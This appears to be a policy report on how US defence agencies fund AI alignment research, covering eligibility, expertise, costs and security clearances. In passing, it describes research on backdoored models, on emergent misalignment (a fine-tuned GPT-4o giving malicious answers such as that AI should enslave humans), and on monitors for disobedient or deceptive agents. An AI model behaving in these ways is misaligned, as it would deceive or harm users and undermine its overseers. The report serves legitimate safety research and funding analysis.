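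The ban on FFRDCs and UARCs is the most surprising rule, because these centres have the engineers and security arrangements that many universities lack. This ban and the separate ban on federal agencies, which covers NIST, would together exclude all four bodies that tested the TrojAI teams' work. Johns Hopkins University, for example, may lead a project but may not bring in its own Applied Physics Laboratory, which was one of the four.

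In June, DARPA had asked universities to describe any agreements with UARCs that could give them engineering capacity for large computing projects. The organisers may have changed their minds, or they may want to keep these centres free to evaluate the projects. NIST already takes part in AI Forge through CAISI, which helps guide the research agenda.

### Should universities lead?

DARPA justifies AI Forge by pointing to a gap in commercial research. Military and intelligence agencies need AI that works in life-or-death situations, connects securely to old equipment and meets strict certification standards. DARPA says companies have little reason to concentrate on these problems because solving them brings no immediate commercial return.

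Marge argues for pairing universities with companies because each has something the other lacks. Companies have very capable models and a lot of computing power, while universities do deep research and train the next generation of researchers. He told DARPA that some work is "difficult to pursue in either environment alone."

The licensing rules also give universities an advantage. Several competing labs can use a tool that a university has released openly, whereas a lab would have less reason to give its rivals a tool it had built at its own expense. DARPA hopes successful projects will show companies which lines of research are worth their own money.

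The claim that industry neglects these problems is more convincing for some than for others. Governments have a specialised need for AI agents that can work across several levels of classified information without leaking any. But commercial developers also want to know why their models fail and how to keep agents under control, and Anthropic was already studying backdoored language models while TrojAI was running. If universities lead the work in areas like these, their researchers will often have less access to the best models than researchers at the labs do.

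DARPA's questions to universities point to some practical weaknesses in universities. The agency asked whether each one had ever signed a subcontract with federal terms within 30 days of selection and, if not, which terms usually caused the delay, such as intellectual property rights or limits on publication. It also asked who could supply the engineers for research on frontier-scale computing. A well-staffed company might answer these questions more easily than a university department.

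The 12-month limit also makes it harder to take part, because a professor who has to recruit a postdoctoral researcher could lose several months of the project before the new person starts. Groups that already have the right people and a working method are therefore likely to do best. This may favour large research universities, even though every university is limited to one abstract. The citizenship rule narrows the choice further, since a university's leading expert on a challenge may be in the country on a visa.

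A programme could keep the partnerships but let any capable organisation lead, as XAI did. Some of XAI's work closest to modern interpretability came from contractor-led teams, which is a reason to doubt that a university has to lead. But XAI's results can't show which arrangement works better, and neither will AI Forge's, because a university will lead every project.

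## Where does the expertise in alignment and interpretability sit?

The available counts only partly support the common claim that the leading alignment experts work at frontier labs and safety nonprofits. Labs and nonprofits employ more than half of the dedicated researchers in the most detailed count, and the labs' papers attract the most citations, but universities publish more papers and start-ups have some of the larger interpretability teams. The claim also treats skilled people, access to the inside of frontier models, and computing power as one thing, but organisations that have one don't always have the others.

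### Counts of people

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 67 active organisations in technical AI safety, with the equivalent of 604 full-time staff. For each one he looked at the team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. He grouped the organisations by research topic. Sorting them by employer instead gives roughly this split:

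| Employer | Full-time staff | Share | Largest entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits | 254 | 42% | METR 31, Apart Research 30, MATS 20 |
| Universities | 136 | 23% | Stanford Center for AI Safety 20, David Krueger's group 15 |
| Frontier labs | 90 | 15% | Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 |
| Other companies | 73 | 12% | Goodfire 29, Conjecture 10 |
| Government bodies | 51 | 8% | UK AI Security Institute 50 |

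The nonprofit figure overstates how many people could take on a research contract. About 78 of the 254 are at MATS, Apart Research, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which largely train or host researchers. The figure also counts a new graduate the same as the head of a research team.

The lab figure is probably too low. McAleese counted only teams that work full-time on safety or interpretability, and one reader told him that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and got a much higher number: 373 safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic, according to *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a March 2026 Bloomberg column reprinted by Mint. The count included people working on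 security and users' mental health as well as alignment, along with temporary fellows and people who report bugs for a reward. Three of the labs still said the estimate was too low, but declined to give their own.

If Glass.ai's count of 373 replaced McAleese's 85 for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the labs' share would rise from 15% to about 42%, well ahead of the nonprofits. The labs' share of alignment researchers in the narrow sense is probably between those two percentages.

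McAleese's method also misses academics who spend only part of their time on safety, and his list contains no defence contractor, FFRDC or UARC. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and Sandia have relevant experience, having helped run TrojAI's tests on backdoored models. Both laboratories' absence from the list suggests that it partly reflects who belongs to the AI safety community.

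The largest entry in McAleese's count is a government body, Britain's AI Security Institute, which had about 50 technical staff. Its American counterpart, CAISI, appears only in his separate list of non-technical organisations, with 10 staff. British officials can therefore ask colleagues for advice on an alignment proposal, while American programme managers are more likely to need outside help.

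### Start-ups and university groups

Interpretability is less concentrated in labs and nonprofits than alignment as a whole. The organisations McAleese classes as interpretability groups have about 122 staff. Anthropic accounts for 40, three start-ups (Goodfire, Tilde and Guide Labs) for 38, nonprofits such as Transluce and Timaeus for 27, and two university groups for 17. The split is rough because he counts all of Anthropic's safety staff under interpretability and puts all of Google DeepMind's in another category.

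Goodfire alone had 29 people, almost twice as many as OpenAI's entry. A start-up like this has some of a lab's expertise but no frontier model to protect, and it may want customers for its tools. The university groups are smaller. David Bau's at Northeastern University had 12 people and Max Tegmark's at MIT had five. But these groups train many of the people everyone else hires.

Interpretability specialists work at a mix of AI labs, universities and other organisations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field's unsolved problems, has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception), EleutherAI, Harvard, MIT, King's College London and the start-up Leap Laboratories. Because people invite colleagues they know, the author list is a poor guide to how specialists are distributed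 across the field, but it is decent evidence that those at labs regard people elsewhere as their peers.

### Counts of papers and citations

Universities look much stronger in counts of papers. ETO's *AI safety*, a page from a Georgetown University project that tracks research, counts articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author from each organisation. The top six are all academic institutions. Carnegie Mellon leads with 646 articles, ahead of Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley.

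But ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that ETO defines safety very broadly and uses a machine learning model to pick out the articles. The results include work that few alignment researchers would consider part of their field. The ten companies with the most articles include Robert Bosch, the German engineering company, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues made a narrower comparison in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). They used an AI model to identify 1,178 papers about safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI, written at five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. They divided credit for each paper by its authors' affiliations, so if two of four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received half a paper and half of its citations.

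Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. The companies' lead mostly disappeared when Strauss and colleagues counted papers instead, although Google DeepMind still published more than any of the universities. The two measures differed most for generative AI as a whole, where OpenAI's 64 papers had 17,709 citations and Carnegie Mellon's 878 papers had 17,030.

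The citation figures leave out nonprofits, so they can't be used to test the half of the claim about METR or Redwood Research. They also depend on where companies publish. Anthropic publishes its interpretability and alignment work on its own website, and the database Strauss and colleagues used had none of Anthropic's papers until they added them. One OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations seems to be missing, so the labs' lead may be larger than the figures suggest.

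Citations are an imperfect sign of expertise, however. Researchers may cite a lab's paper because it describes a model they use, and Strauss and colleagues point out that academics often establish the concepts that labs later refine. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) also finds that research funded by large technology companies is more insular, so some of the citations may come from a fairly closed group.

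Paper counts are also becoming a less reliable measure of expertise. Submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, a specialist meeting, rose from 143 in 2024 to 801 in 2026. *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, by the workshop's organisers (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026), reports that the share of submissions with a single author rose from 9% to 24%, and that these papers tended to contain more AI-generated text. The field is clearly growing, but a programme manager shouldn't assume that the number of experts has grown as fast as the number of submissions.

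According to *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), academics and companies write AI preprints together at about a third to a half of the rate that random pairing would produce. A programme that requires them to work together, as AI Forge is intended to, would therefore be an attempt to change how most of the field works.

### Which research needs a lab's own model?

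Most outside evaluators have only what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls black-box access, which lets them query a model but not look inside it. White-box access also lets researchers retrain the model and see its activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) and gradients (which show how a change to each weight would affect the result).

Research on "emergent misalignment" shows what each kind of access allows. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, some of them at the nonprofit Truthful AI, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. The researchers used OpenAI's paid retraining service, which let them change the model without seeing inside it. They also found the effect in open-weight models.

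Researchers at OpenAI explained the effect inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They identified patterns of internal activity, including one linked to a "toxic persona", and changed how misaligned the model was by strengthening or weakening those patterns. Outsiders could not have run that experiment without OpenAI's help.

Outsiders could study much the same question in a different model, though. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues used an open-weight Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and found that removing a single direction in its activity suppressed most of the misaligned behaviour. Two of the four authors worked at Google DeepMind, but the study depended on their skill and didn't require access to Google's private model weights.

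Open-weight models are therefore good enough to discover many mechanisms and to develop methods. Closed models matter most for testing whether a result holds for the most capable systems, or for studying one particular product, as Anthropic did in its study of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Moller, in *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)*, objects that the company studying the model also sells it, and notes that the page presenting the research has a "Try Claude" button at the top. Outsiders without white-box access can't fully check the findings, though Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't make them wrong.

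The main objection to giving outsiders that access is that someone who sees enough activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct parts of the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that researchers could work at the lab's offices, or through an interface that leaves the weights on the lab's servers. Both options reduce the risk but need the lab's consent and some of its engineers' time, so a funding agency can't obtain this kind of access just by choosing a better university.

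### Computing power

Computing power is easier to buy, but researchers still need it to study models with open weights. A model with 32 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 64 gigabytes and fits on one data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. At the same precision, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes and needs at least 25 such chips just to load. Many university groups can study the smaller model, but far fewer can do serious work on the larger one.

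MIT Sloan describes an older study in which industry's AI models were on average 29 times larger than academia's. Model size is only a proxy for computing power, and the figure is too old to measure the gap today, but there is little reason to think universities have caught up.

Shared facilities can help by letting researchers run experiments remotely on the internals of large open-weight models. The NSF has funded one, the National Deep Inference Fabric, which Bau leads. AI Forge's cloud credits could serve a similar purpose. Neither would give a university enough computing power to train a frontier model, though most interpretability research doesn't require that.

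### What defence contractors and research institutes add

There is no comparable count of alignment researchers at defence integrators (large contractors that combine many suppliers' technology into a working military system), SRI or the Applied Physics Laboratory. These organisations probably have fewer than the AI labs, but they have other things a programme needs.

Some government-funded alignment research would need staff with security clearances. A safety nonprofit could develop a backdoor detector in the open, but somebody with a clearance would have to try it on a classified system. The work would also need a contract office, and a 15-person nonprofit would have to hire people to run one or take researchers away from their work.

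Safety groups have experience of testing, and METR and Apollo Research may understand better than most defence laboratories how a capable model could cheat on a test. The Applied Physics Laboratory has a different sort of experience, including several years of helping to run TrojAI's hidden tests. Some defence programmes also need a physical test range, which no interpretability start-up is likely to own.

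Defence organisations are also used to handing work over to its users. An academic project can reasonably end with a paper and some code, but a military unit needs software that runs on its existing equipment, training for the people who use it, and someone to call when it breaks. This experience matters less for basic research on how models form goals, which may produce nothing to hand over for years.

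DARPA has combined these strengths before. Raytheon BBN's XAI team matched neurons to concepts using a technique from its partners at MIT, where Bau was then a doctoral student. The prime contractor therefore needed to know whom to bring in, without having to be the leading expert on everything itself.

The table below compares typical organisations of each type. These are judgements from uneven evidence, and individual organisations differ.

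| Performer | Alignment and interpretability staff | Access to frontier internals | Computing power | Cleared staff and contract office | Testing and handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | Many, in large teams | Full, for its own models | Very high | Varies | Strong on its own models and products |
| Safety nonprofit | Many across the sector, in small teams | Only if a lab agrees | Low to moderate | Usually little | Strong on model tests, little military handover |
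| Interpretability start-up | Few companies, some with sizeable teams | Only if a lab agrees | Moderate | Usually little | Makes tools for customers, little military testing |
| University | Many, often part-time on safety | Only if a lab agrees | Usually low, with some shared facilities | Contract office, few cleared staff | Strong on experiments, weaker on handover |
| Defence integrator | Probably few | Only if a lab agrees | Moderate to high | Strong | Strong on military systems |
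| SRI, FFRDC or UARC | Some, but no public count | Only if a lab agrees | Moderate to high | Strong | Strong, particularly on independent tests |

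## May a nonprofit, a frontier lab or a foreign organisation compete?

Nonprofits, frontier labs and foreign organisations may normally compete for DARPA's money, although AI Forge lets only universities and military academies lead. DARPA usually lets "all responsible sources capable of satisfying the Government's needs" submit proposals. In procurement, "responsible" means having adequate finances and a sound record, and it doesn't require experience of defence work. A small nonprofit is more likely to struggle with registration, accounting and the wait for payment.

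### Who may propose

The rule has changed little in ten years. It appears in both DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call that produced the XAI teams, and DARPA's *Defense Sciences Office (DSO) Office-wide BAA* (2026). The newer call is open until August 2027 to ideas that fit no existing programme in the office, including ideas about AI. The Information Innovation Office, which ran XAI, had a similar open call, but it temporarily stopped accepting new abstracts in June, according to DARPA's *Information Innovation Office (I2O) Office-Wide Broad Agency Announcement* (2026). An eligible nonprofit may therefore have no obvious place to send a good idea.

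One example close to alignment is CLARA, a 2026 DARPA programme. It pays teams to combine machine learning with automated reasoning (software that draws conclusions by explicit logical rules) so that people can verify how a system reached its answer. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* gives the terms as up to $2 million per project for 15 months, with an optional nine more. DARPA's *Disruptioneering* (2025), the parent announcement for CLARA, repeats the open rule, so a safety nonprofit or a frontier lab could have led a team.

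FFRDCs, UARCs and government laboratories face much tighter limits. Federal rules restrict FFRDCs from competing because they could use their long-term government work and their access to data that ordinary bidders never see, including other companies' secrets, against private bidders. DARPA's *Proposer Instructions* (2024) requires an FFRDC, even as a subawardee, to show that the private sector cannot supply the work and to attach a letter from its sponsor that cites its legal authority to compete. A government laboratory must also show that the private sector cannot supply the work and cite a law that lets it compete.

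Individual calls can relax or tighten these limits, as the table shows.

| Organisation | XAI, 2016 | CLARA, 2026 | Defense Sciences Office call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company, including a frontier lab | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US university or nonprofit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign organisation | Yes, within security and export laws | Yes, within security and export laws | Yes, within security and export laws |
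| FFRDC | Only on the conditions above | Special instructions | No |
| UARC | No separate rule | Special instructions | No |
| Government laboratory | Only on the conditions above | Special instructions | No |

CLARA's special instructions came in an amendment, in which DARPA (2026) also gave everyone until 17 April to propose.

IARPA has moved towards other transaction agreements for prototypes, which it uses for its newest AI programmes, according to ExecutiveGov's *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities*. Granted AI, a website that summarises funding calls, reports that IARPA wants at least one non-traditional defence contractor or nonprofit research institution to take a significant part. If so, a traditional contractor would have a reason to partner with a safety nonprofit.

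IARPA also runs a Solutions Marketplace, where organisations submit ideas outside any one programme. A panel of experts from the intelligence agencies, industry and academia assesses each idea. If the official in charge then finds it "awardable", IARPA can fund it later without a new competition. A lab might hesitate to describe unpublished methods to a panel that includes people from industry. Granted AI lists nonprofits among those invited and adds foreign entities "in some cases", which sounds narrower than DARPA's rule. These are second-hand summaries, and eligibility depends on the official notice for each programme.

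### Foreign organisations, foreign staff and foreign ties

DARPA has separate rules for an organisation's country, its researchers' nationality and their links to particular governments. A foreign organisation may take part if it complies with the security rules, export control laws and nondisclosure agreements that apply to the project. Export control laws can keep it out of a project that uses controlled military data, even when the call is open to it.

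Rules on nationality vary from call to call. DARPA's Young Faculty Award is open to early-career researchers, including those at nonprofit research institutions, but requires a US employer. It also restricts senior roles for citizens of China, Cuba, Russia, Iran, Venezuela and North Korea. DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) says that the CLARA programme does not rule out Chinese citizens on H-1B visas as key researchers. It also says that a bidder can add an American who works abroad, perhaps with steps to reduce the risk.

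DARPA checks for foreign ties after the scientific review, once it has selected a proposal for fundamental research. The senior and key researchers complete two standard forms covering their careers and all their current and pending support, including gifts of equipment or staff time. DARPA compares the forms with public information and with a Department of Defense matrix that sets out which ties need action (DARPA, 2025). It looks for links to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, such as funding from a body connected to one of those governments.

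DARPA says that it collects no information on national origin for the review. The review would probably flag a Canadian researcher who holds a paid post at a Chinese state university, while a Chinese researcher with no such links might pass. If DARPA finds a risk, it tries to agree on a remedy with the researcher's institution, and it may refuse the award if they cannot agree. The institution can then challenge the decision, and a senior research office in the Department of Defense mediates.

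The department cannot fund a project if one of its key researchers belongs to a malign foreign talent programme, a type of recruitment scheme that US law treats as a threat to research. It also cannot fund an institution that has no policy on such schemes. A small safety nonprofit could easily break the second rule because nobody had thought to write a policy, but it could fix that in a few days.

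After the award, a nonprofit that learns of a prohibited tie must still report it within five business days, and the government then has 30 business days to look into it. The nonprofit must require the same reporting from its subawardees. DARPA's figures for time to award exclude the security review, so a team may wait longer than the published target.

### When an organisation wants two roles

DARPA's strictest conflict rule bars a technical support contractor for any DARPA office from doing research for the agency at the same time, unless it gets a waiver. Johns Hopkins APL's *DARPA Subcontractor Organizational Conflict of Interest Mitigation Requirement* (2015) defines a research performer to include subcontractors, so joining another organisation's team does not avoid the rule. A safety nonprofit that accepts a small support contract to advise DARPA on alignment could therefore make itself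 ineligible for a much larger research award.

DARPA also makes bidders address four limits in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main rulebook for contracts. Broadly, a contractor that directs the technical design of a system should not then supply it, and one that writes a specification should not compete for the resulting work. The other two cover contractors that would evaluate their own products or that have seen a competitor's secrets during government work. All four have exceptions.

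A frontier lab could usually help to define a problem and then be funded to solve it. The limit on specifications is aimed at contractors that write the statement of work, with exceptions where several contractors contributed or where the contractor did the development work. AI Forge's workshop with eight companies, which led to a public list of problems, is very different from one lab drafting a call that only it could win. A lab that attended would still have had months longer than its rivals to think about the problem, so it should disclose its part, and the agency should publish whatever the lab learned.

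A lab whose models are under test may also receive research money, and it might be the only organisation able to repair them. But it should not design the tests or score the results, because it has an interest in a good score. The XAI programme avoided this conflict of interest because the government supplied the evaluator and took no bids for that role. An alignment programme could do the same, with the lab as a performer and an independent body running hidden tests on the lab's models.

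Whether a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models may compete depends on whose work it would be judging. It could test a lab's models under a private agreement and take DARPA money for unrelated research, as long as it disclosed the agreement. A rule like GARD's would probably stop it from being both evaluator and performer in the same part of a programme. A less obvious conflict arises if DARPA hires the nonprofit to judge a lab that gives it free access to models. The nonprofit might fear losing that access after a harsh report, and it would have seen secrets that could help it in a later competition. A mitigation plan might assign different staff to the two jobs and guarantee the access in writing, but an organisation of 25 people would struggle to find separate staff.

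CLARA allows an organisation to join several research teams if it explains how the tasks differ, how it will protect each team's information and how it will find enough staff. The government will not pay twice for the same work. A nonprofit with a rare skill, such as measuring whether a model is deceiving its users, could therefore work for two or three lead organisations.

Disclosing even a minor conflict of interest matters, because the Disruptioneering terms allow DARPA to reject a proposal for an undisclosed conflict before anyone evaluates the science.

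### From being allowed to being able

A newcomer has to register in the System for Award Management, the federal database of organisations that do business with the government. DARPA says a new registration takes 7 to 10 business days on average. Grants.gov, the website for grant and cooperative agreement proposals, requires a separate registration that DARPA warns can take four weeks, so an organisation that finds a call three weeks before the deadline may be too late.

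The accounting requirements depend on the type of agreement. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays what the work cost, so it needs reliable accounts. DARPA's *Proposer Instructions* (2024) for procurement contracts requires an organisation without an approved accounting system to complete Standard Form 1408, which the government uses to check whether the system is adequate. In practice, the nonprofit has to record staff hours by project, keep each project's costs apart from shared costs such as rent, and separate out costs that the government refuses to pay, such as alcohol and fundraising. Many nonprofits that rely on donations have never needed to do this.

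CLARA avoids much of this accounting by using an other transaction agreement with fixed payments for agreed milestones, but it still carries risks for a small team. DARPA told bidders to budget as if they would win both of the programme's hackathons, worth up to $60,000 in total, but only the best team in each gets the payment. A team that asks for the full $2 million and wins neither would receive $1.94 million. Teams must also buy their own computing power. Agreements of this type sometimes require performers to cover a third of the cost, but GrantExec's *Disruptioneering Program*, a summary of the terms, says nonprofit research institutions are exempt.

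Overhead is the running costs that an organisation can't assign to a single project, such as accounting, rent and insurance. Large universities negotiate an overhead rate with the government. A newcomer usually has no rate, because it needs a federal award before an agency will negotiate one. Since October 2024, the federal rules for grants and cooperative agreements (the Uniform Guidance) have let an organisation without a negotiated rate charge a default rate of up to 15%.

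The 15% applies to "modified total direct costs", which include salaries, benefits, travel, services and the first $50,000 of each subaward, but not equipment or rent. The default does not apply to cost-reimbursement contracts under the FAR, so the nonprofit would have to propose and defend its own rate for those.

A US nonprofit that spends $1 million or more of federal money in a financial year must also commission a "single audit", which checks both its accounts and its compliance with the terms of its awards. A nonprofit whose only federal money is a $1.5 million award would need the audit if it spent the whole award in one financial year, but not if it spread the spending evenly over two.

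### A 25-person nonprofit asks for $1.5 million

Suppose a US safety nonprofit with 25 staff wants $1.5 million for a year of research and applies to the Defense Sciences Office's open call. It asks for a cooperative agreement because the 15% default applies and because the call does not require cooperative agreements to meet the cybersecurity standard it sets for contracts and other transactions. Every direct cost in the table is an assumption.

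| Item | Cost | Counts towards overhead? |
|---|---|---|
| Four researchers at $200,000 | $800,000 | Yes |
| Benefits at 25% of salary | $200,000 | Yes |
| Cloud computing | $170,000 | Yes |
| Travel and supplies | $30,000 | Yes |
| One server | $120,000 | No, because it is equipment |
| Overhead at 15% of $1.2 million | $180,000 | |
| Total | $1,500,000 | |

Suppose the nonprofit has 20 researchers and five managers and operations staff, and its shared costs come to $1.8 million a year. The four researchers on the project are a fifth of the research staff, so their fair share of those costs is $360,000. The award pays half of that. Donors have to cover the other $180,000, so the nonprofit loses money on the award.

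A negotiated rate would help, but it would not create new money. The nonprofit's true rate in this example is 30%, because $360,000 is 30% of $1.2 million. If B is the spending that counts towards overhead, a total of $1.5 million at that rate means

1.3B + $120,000 = $1,500,000

so B is about $1.06 million. The nonprofit would no longer need a subsidy from donors, but it would have $138,000 less for researchers, computing and travel.

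Applicants could also wait months for an award. The call requires a short summary or abstract before a full proposal, and DARPA aims to reply to it within 30 days. If writing the proposal then takes 45 days, DARPA's review 90 and negotiating the agreement 60, the whole process would take 225 days, or about seven and a half months. A difficult security review could add to that. CLARA's schedule was quicker, with a target of 60 days between the proposal deadline and the awards. The Defense Sciences Office also offers to make awards of up to $2 million within 30 days of selection, but that option appears to cover only contracts and other transactions.

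Having one researcher and one operations manager work full-time on the proposal for those 45 days costs about $53,000 in pay and benefits. Employing the four researchers for the 225 days until the award arrives costs about $616,000. Donors may be happy to fund their other work in the meantime, but a nonprofit that hired four new people in the hope of winning would be taking a serious risk.

The nonprofit still has a cash problem after it wins, because the government often pays in arrears. Suppose it invoices at the end of each month and is paid 45 days later. It buys the server in the first month and spends $130,000 a month on everything else, including the project's full share of overhead. By the time the first payment arrives, in the middle of the third month, the nonprofit has spent $445,000.

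It therefore needs about $500,000 in reserve, including the cost of the proposal. At the end of the year it is still $410,000 out of pocket, with $230,000 in unpaid invoices and $180,000 in overhead that it will never recover. Federal rules allow advance payments under cooperative agreements, which would remove most of the cash problem but would not reduce the loss on overhead.

These sums would be negligible for a frontier lab. For a nonprofit of this size, half a million dollars is nearly a month's spending. A well-funded nonprofit could manage, but one that relies on each new grant to keep operating probably could not.

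### If the nonprofit is British

A British nonprofit could send the same proposal to the same office, since the call accepts proposals from outside the US. But the foreign universities in XAI all took part as partners, so a British group may find it easier to join a US team than to lead one.

Registration takes longer because a foreign organisation needs a NATO supplier code before it can complete its entry in the federal database. The budget must be in US dollars, but most salaries would be in pounds. If the dollar fell by 5% against the pound after the award, $1 million of British staff costs would become about $1.05 million, and the nonprofit would have to cover the difference. It should also ask DARPA early whether it may use the 15% default rate, since agencies have some discretion in applying the cost rules abroad.

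The researchers would go through the same security review. Britain is not one of the four countries of concern, so British nationality and funding should not cause trouble in themselves. A joint project with a Chinese university might cause trouble, even if it was about AI safety and the British government had encouraged it.

A bidder's office equipment could also be a problem. US law generally forbids contracts with organisations that rely on certain telecommunications and video surveillance equipment from Chinese companies such as Huawei and Hikvision, even if the equipment has nothing to do with the project. DARPA therefore makes bidders state whether they use such equipment. To answer, a British nonprofit that rents rooms in a shared building might have to ask its landlord which company made the security cameras.

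## Would researchers need security clearances?

Most researchers would not need a clearance, because the programmes closest to alignment have mainly paid for open research. Researchers would need one to test a method on a real military or intelligence system, so an organisation without clearances may never see how its method performs where the government wants to use it.

### Where classified work begins

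AI Forge projects count as fundamental research, and GovSignals asks applicants for only the most basic protection of government information. DARPA's *CLARA* also describes its programme as fundamental research. DARPA asked each CLARA team for an unclassified problem to work on and strongly preferred open data.

TrojAI was just as open, although an intelligence agency, IARPA, ran it. According to the U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), IARPA wanted the teams' source code in a public repository and planned to publish the messages from their shared Slack workspace after the programme ended.

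An intelligence agency can afford this because a general method gives little away. A technique for finding backdoors in image classifiers works much the same way on road signs as on missile launchers. Secrecy usually enters with one of three things:

- **Real threat data.** A report on how a foreign government tampers with AI models might reveal who supplied the information.
- **Deployed military systems.** A list of inputs that make a particular drone miss its target would be useful to an enemy.
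- **Intelligence uses.** The logs of an analyst's AI agent would show what the analyst was looking for.

A university could develop a monitor for disobedient AI agents on public coding tasks, for example, but testing the monitor on an agent that plans real operations would require somebody to read those plans.

DARPA expected SABER, its programme on attacking battlefield AI, to involve work at the unclassified, controlled unclassified information (CUI) and Secret levels (*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, 2025). Everyone at the test events needs at least a Secret clearance, but DARPA told bidders that "likely a good amount" of the research between events could be unclassified. SABER excludes generative AI, so it is not an alignment programme, but a test of a language model agent inside a weapons system would probably have similar rules.

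### Protecting unclassified information

The lowest level of restriction covers federal contract information, which is information that the government and a contractor produce under a contract and don't intend to publish. The contractor has to follow 15 basic rules, such as limiting who can log in and scanning for malicious software. AI Forge requires this level, but universities still working towards it may apply. A small nonprofit could probably reach it in a few weeks.

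Controlled unclassified information (CUI) has stricter protection requirements. It can include technical data on military equipment or details of a system's weaknesses. The Department of Defense checks how contractors protect it through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which has three levels. Level 1 consists of the 15 basic rules, Level 2 is a NIST standard with 110 requirements, and Level 3 adds 24 more for high-value CUI. According to Cooley's *DoD Releases Long-Awaited Final Rule Implementing Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Contract Clause* (2025), the department begins requiring Level 2 certificates from outside assessors at contract award on 10 November 2026, after a phase in which contractors assessed themselves.

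The Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) generally doesn't apply to fundamental research. But if the department finds controlled unclassified information (CUI) in a project, its safeguarding rules apply even when the research is fundamental, according to *CMMC Overview Update* (2025) from COGR, an association of research universities. According to EDUCAUSE Review's *DFARS Changes to Integrate CMMC Requirements Effective November 10* (2025), the CMMC duties don't begin until someone establishes that a project has actual CUI, so a university may have time to prepare.

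For AI researchers, the main difficulty with controlled unclassified information (CUI) is likely to be computing. They can't put it on an ordinary cloud account or paste it into a commercial chatbot, because any cloud service that holds CUI has to meet a federal security standard. A group that normally rents the cheapest chips would have to pay for an approved service or build a separate system.

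DARPA's SABER programme shows how controlled unclassified information (CUI) can exclude a newcomer before it has written a proposal. The programme's security guide set out which parts were classified, but the guide was itself CUI. To get a copy, a bidder had to send evidence of its cybersecurity rating within 19 days of the call. A safety nonprofit with no rating could not find out which parts of SABER it might have done in the open.

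### Clearing people

A personal clearance is the government's decision that someone may access classified information up to a certain level, such as Secret or Top Secret. Researchers cannot apply for one themselves; their employer has to start the process. *Can a Company Sponsor a Security Clearance*, a guide from a jobs site for cleared workers, explains that the access must be essential to a classified contract. A nonprofit therefore can't get its staff cleared in advance in the hope of winning such a contract.

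The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) investigates matters such as an applicant's finances, drug use and foreign contacts. Only US citizens can get a clearance. Non-citizens can get a limited authorisation in rare cases, but no programme could rely on that for its staffing.

ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site, reports DCSA's latest average times for people who work for contractors:

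| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

These averages cover all cases, whereas DCSA used to report only the fastest 90%. By that older measure, ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reports 156 days for Secret and 227 for Top Secret in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026. Part of the apparent increase therefore comes from the change in method.

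Government-wide processing times are shorter, but they are a worse guide for a lab or nonprofit than the contractor figures. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* (2026) reports 92 days for the fastest 90% of Secret cases and 205 for Top Secret cases. These averages include a very large number of military recruits, according to ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026).

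None of the numbers is very precise. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found significant problems with the reliability of the government's clearance data. The waits could also get longer. DCSA's pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026).

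On average, getting a Secret clearance would take more than half the length of a 12-month project like AI Forge's. DCSA can grant an interim clearance sooner, but some roles require a final one. SABER's prime contractors, for example, needed at least three citizens with final Secret clearances in key management posts.

### Clearing an organisation

Even a researcher with a clearance usually can't do classified work for an employer that lacks a facility clearance. DCSA defines a facility clearance as a finding that a company is eligible for access to classified information, according to AUECO's *How to Become a Cleared Facility* (2022), a presentation to university export control officers. The clearance covers the organisation's managers, ownership and security arrangements as well as its building.

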